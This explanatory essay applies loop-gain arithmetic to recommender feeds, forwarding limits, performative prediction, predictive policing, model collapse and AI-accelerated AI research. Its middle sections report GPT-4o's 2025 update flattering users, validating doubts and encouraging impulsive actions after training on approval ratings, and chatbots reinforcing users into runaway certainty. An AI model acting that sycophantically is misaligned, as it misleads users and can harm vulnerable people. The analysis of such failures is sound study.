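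The treated users saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the same test, gives the increase as 2%, without the "up to". Showing less of the topic apparently didn't reduce engagement on Facebook, which suggests that the feed had been showing these users more of it than they wanted. The test lasted only three weeks, though, and more likes don't necessarily mean more viewing time or revenue. The method also depends on a classifier that can recognise the content, so it works only for problems a company has already identified.

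A topic cap is simpler because it limits a subject's share of the feed for everyone. In the cooking example, with β = 1, a cap of 60% would take effect in round 4, but the user's leaning would continue to grow. If the platform removed the cap in round 20, cooking would immediately jump to 90% of the feed. A cap works as long as it stays in place, but unlike slower updating, it doesn't change the estimate that drives the ranking.

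Deliberate exploration means showing some items that the system does not expect to do well. It dilutes the dominant topic and fills the gap in the training data. The Chinese sleep reminders were accidental exploration, and they illustrate a side effect, since a system that learns more about what people enjoy can keep them watching for longer. Exploration may well broaden a feed at no cost to the company, but it is a poor way to reduce use.

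### Changing what counts as success

A different approach is to change the signal the system maximises. Engagement is a convenient measure of what people want, but people also stop to look at things that annoy them. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the ranked and chronological Twitter feeds of the same users. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts disparaging opposing groups, and these were not necessarily the posts users said they preferred.

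Platforms could rank posts partly by how users rate them in surveys. This would stop the system from treating an angry reply as a recommendation. But most users will never rate most posts, so the system would have to predict their ratings, and those predictions could drift in the same way as predictions of engagement. Comparing two sets of posts also can't show how much less people would use a platform over months of ranking by stated preference.

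Researchers can test other rankings without a platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders their feed. Gauthier and colleagues describe one such experiment on X, in which moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents up or down the feed changed how users felt about the other party. The contrast with the null results for chronological feeds suggests that which posts users see matters more than whether an algorithm chooses them.

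*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. Participants got either an unchanged feed or one of five alternative rankings. Four were designed to reduce polarization and one to improve knowledge of the news. The study reports less polarization without a loss of engagement. If platforms got the same result, they would have little commercial reason to reject such rankings. But people who volunteer to install such an extension may be unusually tolerant of a changed feed. The experiment also leaves each platform's own recommendation system unchanged, and that system continues to train on whatever the volunteers click.

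### Switching ranking off

A chronological feed removes predicted engagement from the ranking. Estimates of how much this reduces engagement vary widely. Luo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people left Facebook or switched to a chronological feed, and put the fall in use or engagement at roughly 20% to 50%. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant drop in engagement when they switched the ranking off.

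Nobody has run the experiment on a whole platform, so Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated it in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The model separates what users see from how they respond, so the researchers could change either one alone. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more sources and the audiences of different sources overlapped more. This happened in every month, and engagement fell modestly.

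By comparison, warning users about misinformation or prompting them to think about accuracy barely changed the structure of the debate in the model. A ranking designed for the study improved variety and overlap while increasing engagement, but it achieved only about a tenth of the chronological feed's gains.

The simulation goes well beyond the field evidence. It covers retweets, not opinions, and it predicts each month from the previous month's real data. It can't show what would happen after a year, once politicians had learned to post more often to stay at the top of a chronological feed.

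The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user. Users have to choose this option themselves, and most participants in the X study had stayed with the default. The study's results also suggest that the option will be less helpful to people who have spent years on a ranked feed than to those who choose it from the start. A platform could help the first group by offering to review the accounts they began to follow because of its recommendations.

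### Forwarding limits

Posts can also become popular without any ranking. On a messaging service such as WhatsApp, each reader may forward a message to several chats, whose members may forward it again. The loop gain is the chance that a reader forwards the message, multiplied by the number of chats they send it to and the number of new readers in each. With a 2% chance, five chats and 20 new readers per chat, the gain is 0.02 × 5 × 20 = 2, and the message spreads until few new readers remain. If people can forward it to only one chat, the gain is 0.4 and the message soon dies out.

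In 2020 WhatsApp introduced a limit of this kind. Once a message had passed through many forwards, users could send it to only one chat at a time. The company said the number of such messages fell by 70%. The rule uses only a count of forwards, so it works on encrypted messages and nobody has to judge which claims are false. It also slows useful messages that spread the same way, such as flood warnings.

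The limit makes forwarding more tedious but doesn't prevent it, because a determined user can send the message to one chat after another. People can also copy the text into a new message, which resets the count. Large groups weaken the limit too. At the same 2% chance of forwarding, a single chat with 200 new readers gives a gain of 4, so a service that limits forwarding also needs to limit group size.

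## Models retrained on data they have influenced

Models other than recommender systems also change the data their developers later train them on. A bank that predicts defaults charges risky customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Police officers sent to places where crime is forecast record more crime there. Companies that train language models collect web text that includes text generated by earlier models. In each case, retraining creates a feedback loop, and its effects depend largely on how much the model changes the data.

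### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which such a loop is sure to settle. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's model, a developer deploys a predictor, waits for the data to respond, fits the best predictor to the new data, and repeats. The process has settled when retraining returns the predictor already in use.

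The condition depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data react. If the predictor's settings change by 1 unit, the data shift by at most ε.
- The smoothness, β, concerns the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. If the data or the settings shift by 1 unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have. With a high γ, the loss is a steep-sided bowl, and only a strong push moves its lowest point far.

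If the deployed predictor changes by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. The slope increases by at least γ per unit of distance, so the minimum of the loss, where retraining puts the next predictor, moves by at most βεd/γ. The loop gain, which is the ratio of this movement to the original change, is therefore at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, the gain is below 1, and each retraining brings the predictor closer to a single stable one.

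One of the paper's examples reduces to simple arithmetic. To put it in terms of a bank, suppose the bank would lose £1 on every £100 it lent if it ignored its forecasts. Instead it raises interest to cover the losses it predicts, and each £1 of predicted loss causes a further ε pounds of real loss. Retraining then gives:

next prediction = 1 + ε × present prediction

The example uses squared error as its loss, for which β and γ are equal, so the threshold is ε = 1.

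| Retraining | Predicted loss, ε = 0.5 | Predicted loss, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| 2 | £1.50 | £2.20 |
| 3 | £1.75 | £3.64 |
| 4 | £1.88 | £5.37 |
| 10 | £2.00 | £25.96 |

When ε is 0.5, the prediction settles at £2. When ε is 1.2, each retraining raises the prediction by more than the last. It passes £100, the full amount of the loan, at the 17th retraining, though a real bank would have stopped lending by then.

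The bank whose retraining settles has an accurate forecast, but acting on that forecast has doubled its losses. A stable predictor can also be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the predictor with the largest error of all. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range that meets the condition for stability.

A loop may still settle when ε exceeds γ/β, because that limit covers the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using data on 18,357 people. In the simulation, people could change three of their ten recorded details, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. The loop also settled at small values of ε when the lender updated its predictor in small steps, although none of those values met the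 stricter condition under which the researchers had proved that gradual updates settle.

Some loops have no stable predictor. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can happen when people act only once a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose drivers avoid a road if an app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, and a jam forms only if they take it. After a day with a jam, the retrained model predicts another, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. After a clear day, it predicts a clear road, so drivers take it and a jam forms.

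This is negative feedback that over-corrects, and slower updates can damp it. Suppose raising the prediction by one unit lowers the outcome by 1.2 units. Each full retraining then multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by −1.2, so the swings grow. If the developer moves the predictor only halfway to its retrained value, the multiplier becomes −0.1 and the swings quickly die out. For the bank with ε at 1.2, half-steps only reduce the loop gain from 1.2 to 1.1, so the predicted loss still runs away, but more slowly.

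Outside data work better against positive feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the model cannot influence a share α of its data, the ceiling on the loop gain is multiplied by 1 − α. If half of the bank's records come from borrowers whose interest rate never depended on a forecast, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The predicted loss then settles at £2.50 per £100, but the bank actually loses £4 on customers whose rate depends on the forecast and £1 on the others, so the forecast is wrong for both groups. A large outside change that affects these data, such as a recession, also moves the point at which the loop settles.

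### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

A police force often learns nothing about crime in places it did not patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn in which each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B.

1. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area with that colour, and puts the ball back.
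2. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the force never learns this, because the share of red balls in the urn settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, sending patrols in proportion to crime would give area B 52% of them. In the urn model, area B eventually gets all of them, because each recorded crime leads to more patrols in the same area, and patrols in area B record crimes slightly more often.

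The runaway can take a very long time. On average, whenever area A's records grow tenfold, area B's grow about 12.6-fold, so the ratio of B's records to A's rises by only 26%. If both areas start with the same large number of records, area B will not hold 90% of the total until area A's records have grown about 3.5-billion-fold. The runaway is much faster if the crime rates differ more, or if the force discards old records, because each new record then counts for more.

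Ensign and colleagues simulated a faster case using drug crime data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the area with the most past incidents ended up with all the patrols, although estimated drug use justified 57% for that area and 43% for the runner-up. The starting records were also misleading, because past incidents differed 87-fold between the top area (609) and a randomly chosen area (seven), while estimated daily drug use differed only 1.6-fold.

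Correcting the measurements damps the feedback loop in this case. Ensign and colleagues discard each crime that a patrol discovers with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to its area. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to area A and 100 to area B, and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. The officers record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The force then keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, leaving nine from each.

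In the Oakland simulations, this correction brought the patrols close to the right proportions. It also worked on PredPol, a commercial forecasting program whose uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the right value. A police force can apply the method without access to the program's code, because the method changes only the records fed into the program.

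The correction throws away most of the data, 82 of the 100 records in the example. A police force could instead keep every record and give more weight to those from rarely visited areas, as survey statisticians do with people they were unlikely to sample. Neither method can help once patrols have stopped visiting an area.

Residents' reports also weaken the feedback loop because they come in regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot fully remove the error, but their formula implies that reports remove most of it. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the top Oakland area gets about 60% of patrols, rather than the 100% it would get without reports. The correct share is 57%. Simulated PredPol, however, remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

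All these results assume that patrol discoveries and residents' reports reflect true crime rates. If officers notice twice the share of offences in one area as in the other, the correction preserves that twofold error. The urn also leaves out deterrence, which Perdomo and colleagues mention as an effect of sending more police. Patrols that prevent crime would reduce new records, which is negative feedback. The model proves that record-keeping alone can produce runaway feedback, but a real police force could have a much lower loop gain.

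### Training on the output of earlier models

A language model learns from a finite sample of text which words are likely to follow others, so it can miss anything rare. If an expression makes up one in 10,000 entries of a dataset, a random sample of 10,000 entries leaves it out 37% of the time. A model trained without the expression won't produce it, so a second model trained only on the first one's output can't learn it. Researchers call the resulting decline over generations of models "model collapse".

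Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effects of training on model-generated text using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 20 to 28 points from the first model's 34. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

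In this version of the experiment, each generation's output replaced all the earlier data. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that replacing old training data with new data is unrealistic because old text stays on the web when new text appears. They ran experiments comparing replacement with accumulation, then used a simple mathematical model to explain the results. Each generation in that model fits a linear formula to data, then uses the formula to generate the same number of new data points, with random noise added.

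If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, each model inherits all of its predecessor's error and adds its own. The loop gain is exactly 1, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the points from generation i make up only 1/i of the data when they are added, so their noise adds 1/i² as much to the expected squared error as the first generation's noise did. The total therefore stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's expected squared error, however many generations follow.

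| Generation | Squared error, data replaced | Squared error, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Experiments with language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) fitted this pattern. The models learned from short children's stories. Their error rose over the generations when the data were replaced, and stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from, so the researchers tried replacing the data with an equally large amount of purely model-written text. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories mattered. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those "original" stories, so what protected the models was a fixed source of text, not human authorship.)

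Accumulation was less effective for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error kept rising, although much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even where accumulation keeps the error bounded, the bound can be well above the error of a model trained only on real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for a broad class of models under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also gives artificial examples in which models collapse arbitrarily fast when those assumptions don't hold.

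The dispute is partly about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. In terms of loop gain, the levelling off suggests that the feedback did not run away, but a doubled error is still a serious loss.

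Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on developers deleting their real data, which developers have no reason to do. The researchers take the loss of rare material more seriously. This loss can harm minority groups, who may already be poorly represented in the data, and an average error score can hide it.

### Larger models and filtered data

Developers now generate training text on purpose, so its quality matters as much as its quantity. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with web pages rephrased by a model and with textbook chapters that a model wrote from a few keywords.

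Given enough data, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased pages brought no such gain. A mixture with two thirds textbook chapters did worse than web text alone, and the textbook mixtures showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. Rephrasing probably works better because each new page starts from something a person wrote, so it brings in outside information.

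These results count against a strict reading of a theorem summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), according to which even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. However, Kang and colleagues trained each model once, on text from an existing generator, so they measured only one cycle of the feedback loop. A loss too small to detect after one cycle could add up over ten.

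Some developers already take steps to dampen this feedback loop. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web pages, which its developers mix with the original web text in training to address concerns about model collapse.

Another way to dampen the feedback loop is to check AI-written examples before training on them. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model learned arithmetic from 10 million unchecked examples that another model had generated. It did worse than the generator, despite training on 50 times as many examples. When a perfect checker chose the examples, the new model's accuracy nearly doubled.

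Real checkers make mistakes, and retraining can teach those mistakes to the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without a checker to filter them, but with one they became nearly as clear as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Yi and colleagues also proved that, for a simple statistical model, repeated retraining eventually makes the model match the checker's assumptions about the data, including its biases. A stricter checker changes only how fast this happens. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a filter is safe to use for many rounds.

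Whether a model collapses also depends on where its training data comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from AI-written data without collapsing if its sources are anchored to stable data, but it collapses if any chain of training data leads back to a model with no such anchor. To apply this rule, a developer would need to know where each text came from, and Shumailov and colleagues consider it unclear how anyone could track AI-written text across the web.

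### A chatbot trained on approval

Users' ratings are another kind of filter, and training on them moves a model towards whatever users approve of. In April 2025, such training contributed to a failure in GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

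OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their answers on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so this signal can reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Similarly, a harmful feedback in the Chernobyl reactor stayed hidden as long as stronger effects outweighed it.

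OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were good.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new training signal also rewarded. Flattery would raise the score in both. The expert testers were a more independent check.

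The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Rollback was the damper, and it worked within five days because OpenAI still had a version without the fault, but it could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

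OpenAI then changed its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a release even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good.
- Sycophancy tests are becoming part of the release checks.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.
- Release notes will describe known limitations, even for small updates.

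The volunteer phase slows the loop and gives OpenAI time to react before an update reaches everyone. But volunteers who like flattery will rate it highly too, so the separate sycophancy tests are more likely to catch a repeat of the problem.

We don't know whether this loop would have run away. Completing it would have required training a successor on the more agreeable model's ratings, but OpenAI withdrew the model after a few days. The episode is strong evidence that approval can push a chatbot in a harmful direction, but it provides no estimate of the loop gain.

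### Chatbots and users who reinforce each other

A faster loop runs inside conversations, without retraining. A user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a bolder version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces the company's first statement about the April update. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

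Later reports described more serious cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responds to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot sent them "spiraling". Such cases make mutual reinforcement plausible, but they cannot show how common it is or how much the chatbot strengthened beliefs that were already growing.

The loop gain here is the amount the chatbot's agreement rises per point of user certainty, multiplied by the amount the user's certainty rises per point of agreement. If a 10-point rise in certainty strengthens agreement by 8 points, and each point of agreement adds half a point of certainty, the gain is 0.4 and the belief settles. If each point of agreement adds 1.5 points, the gain is 1.2 and the belief grows until the user is completely convinced. A chatbot that most people use without trouble could therefore produce runaway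 certainty in vulnerable users, and an average over all users would not reveal it.

Developers can make a chatbot less likely to agree with a user just because the user sounds confident by training it to judge ideas on their evidence. Testing this takes long simulated conversations, because a single reply that is slightly too agreeable looks harmless. Friends, doctors and other outside sources can weaken the effect of the chatbot's agreement on the user's confidence, much as keeping real data in the training set stabilizes a language model retrained on its own output. A user who talks mostly to the chatbot loses that protection. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of earlier ones on the chatbot, unless it remembers them. OpenAI found that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

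## AI that speeds up AI research

When an AI company uses its models to do research, those models help improve the next one. In a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a still better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

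Good's argument shows that the feedback is positive, but not that the loop gain is above 1, because each improvement could make the next one so much harder to find that even a better researcher would need more time.

### Software, chips and revenue

AI can speed up its own development through software, chips and revenue, and these three loops run at very different speeds. In the software loop, better algorithms let the same chips do more AI work, and some of that work goes into finding still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this loop could be very fast because it doesn't require new factories.

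In the chip loop, AI helps engineers design better chips, which then run more AI. Companies have to manufacture the chips, build data centres and supply the electricity, so one trip round the loop can take years. How fast a loop grows depends on this delay as well as on its gain. Over six years, a loop with a gain of 1.5 and a three-year trip multiplies a change by 2.25, while a loop with a gain of 1.2 and a six-month trip multiplies it by almost nine.

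In the revenue loop, better models earn more money, which buys more computing power for the next models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

Those figures could reflect a loop gathering speed, but a change in the mix of companies can produce the same pattern. According to Todd, revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and tenfold at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If OpenAI starts with four times Anthropic's revenue, and they grow at a constant 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has risen. AI companies also buy computing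 power with investors' money before the revenue arrives, so revenue is a poor guide to this loop's gain.

### The returns parameter r

The software loop has a simple mathematical model. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all of its research. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that the chips can do, and let K be all the research input so far, counted in researcher-years. With both measured relative to their starting values, the model assumes:

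S = K^r

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times S doubles when K doubles. The model also assumes that research input per month is proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. To double S, the company must multiply K by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
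3. At the same stage of the previous doubling, the AI workforce was half as large.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

At r = 1.2 the multiplier is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19% more time. If the first doubling takes six months, progress is as follows:

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
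|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.0, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | 12.3 years |

In this model, r is also the loop gain if the growth rate is the quantity being fed back. When software efficiency grows by 1% a week, research input does too, and sustained 1% weekly growth in research input supports software growth of about r% a week. The growth rate therefore keeps rising if r is above 1, while if r is below 1 software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

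The model must break down at some point, because at r = 1.2 the doubling times add up to 55 months, after which software would be infinitely efficient. The 30th doubling would take about six days and leave software a billion times as efficient as at the start. Real chips perform a finite number of operations per second, and any task needs some minimum number of them, so r must fall as researchers use up the possible improvements. If r stayed at 1.2 for five doublings and then dropped to 0.8, software would become 32 times as efficient in two years, and then progress would slow. How far software is from its efficiency limit may therefore matter more than the initial value of r.

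Forethought estimates r from past growth rates. For example, if efficiency doubled five times while research input doubled four times, r would be 1.25. Forethought bases efficiency growth on measurements of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and growth in research input on the number of human researchers in each field. It finds that efficiency has probably grown faster than research input, which would put r above 1. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with no new chips.

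Counting researchers could bias the estimate of r in either direction. Computing power also grew in those years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from running more experiments. If later recruits were less productive than earlier researchers, effective research input grew more slowly than the headcount, and the true r is higher. Either error could change the conclusion when r is close to 1, since a fall from 1.2 to 0.9 would turn a runaway loop into one that slows down.

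### Can research labour replace computing power?

The model treats more AI researchers as more research, but researchers need to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With a fixed stock of chips, ten times the labour makes research only 3.5 times as fast. The loop gain drops from r to 0.55r, so the loop runs away only if r is above about 1.8.

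Even this rule may be too generous, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A bakery with one oven gains little from its hundredth baker. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in Greenblatt's rule. Changing σ while keeping his weights makes a very large difference to the result.

| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
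|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.8 | 318 | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, an unlimited number of AI researchers would little more than double the speed of research. History is a poor guide to the value of σ because AI companies have generally added researchers and chips at the same time.

Forethought replies to the sceptics that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. The two grow in proportion, so the gain again depends on r, even if labour is a poor substitute for chips. This is a good argument as long as small experiments remain informative. If researchers can trust a result only after testing it on a model nearly as large as the newest one, and the newest models keep growing, larger experiments use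 up the compute saved.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a different case for labour in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He accepts that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that the field has a long history of missing simple insights for years. Finding an overlooked idea takes more thought than computing power. After watching OpenAI's models solve one open mathematical problem after another, he thinks a similar rapid series of advances in training methods is conceivable as soon as 2027.

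Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes most research progress as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this kind of work, which makes research easier to automate. But if progress comes mainly from trying many things, the supply of chips limits how many things anyone can try.

### Training time, and work that resists automation

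A better training method has little effect on the AI workforce until the company has trained a model with it, which can take months. Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs too. However, a company that uses a doubling in efficiency to halve its training time gives up the better model it could have trained in the original time. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving the tools around an existing model.

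Tasks that AI can't do also slow the loop. If AI makes nine tenths of the work ten times as fast and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its nine tenths instantly, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it in practice, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

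These dampers are inherent, so they slow the loop even when nothing detects a problem and nobody decides to act. But the company running the loop has strong commercial reasons to remove them. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change. According to Anthropic's own retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. As automated review improves, a company can have people review less, which removes a source of delay and a chance for someone to notice a problem.

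### What eight times as much code is worth

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Kwa estimated how much the eightfold increase in code might raise research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This figure hardly depends on σ, which measures how well code can replace other work, and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. Eight times as much code could mean that AI has made coding extremely fast and people now spend little time on it, or that coding is only moderately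 faster and takes up most of their time.

An eightfold increase in code then corresponds to 2.83 times the research labour, which under Greenblatt's rule gives 1.77 times the research speed, not counting any growth in computing power.

The estimated speedup may shrink further because AI often writes longer code for the same job. Kwa's more detailed model, with a correction for length based on an earlier METR trial, puts a researcher's output at 1.84 to 2.08 times what it would be without AI, which implies a pace 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. People also ask AI for programs they wouldn't have written themselves, and some of those are of little use. However, Kwa's main calculation leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and interpreting results, so it may understate the speedup.

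Workers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much. By the autumn, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they produced around 12 times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

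Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for a fourfold gain to be literal, Anthropic would have to value keeping its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without any AI. The article describes this as very unlikely for the models of the time.

Such estimates may be unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) began a new trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably biases the measured speed-up downwards, since they may be the people AI helps most. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work.

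### Has progress itself sped up?

Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids the problem of converting code into research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal test scores, computing data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main findings:

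- Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3.
- Faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration.
- METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training or experiments over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

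The last finding is less relevant to the argument about labour and chips than it seems. According to Kwa, computing power is tripling every year. A company whose supply grows that quickly may not run short of computing power for experiments, but the software model describes a company that gets no new chips.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the public part of the reasoning. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and researchers said that cheap AI labour let them try ideas they would otherwise have skipped. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

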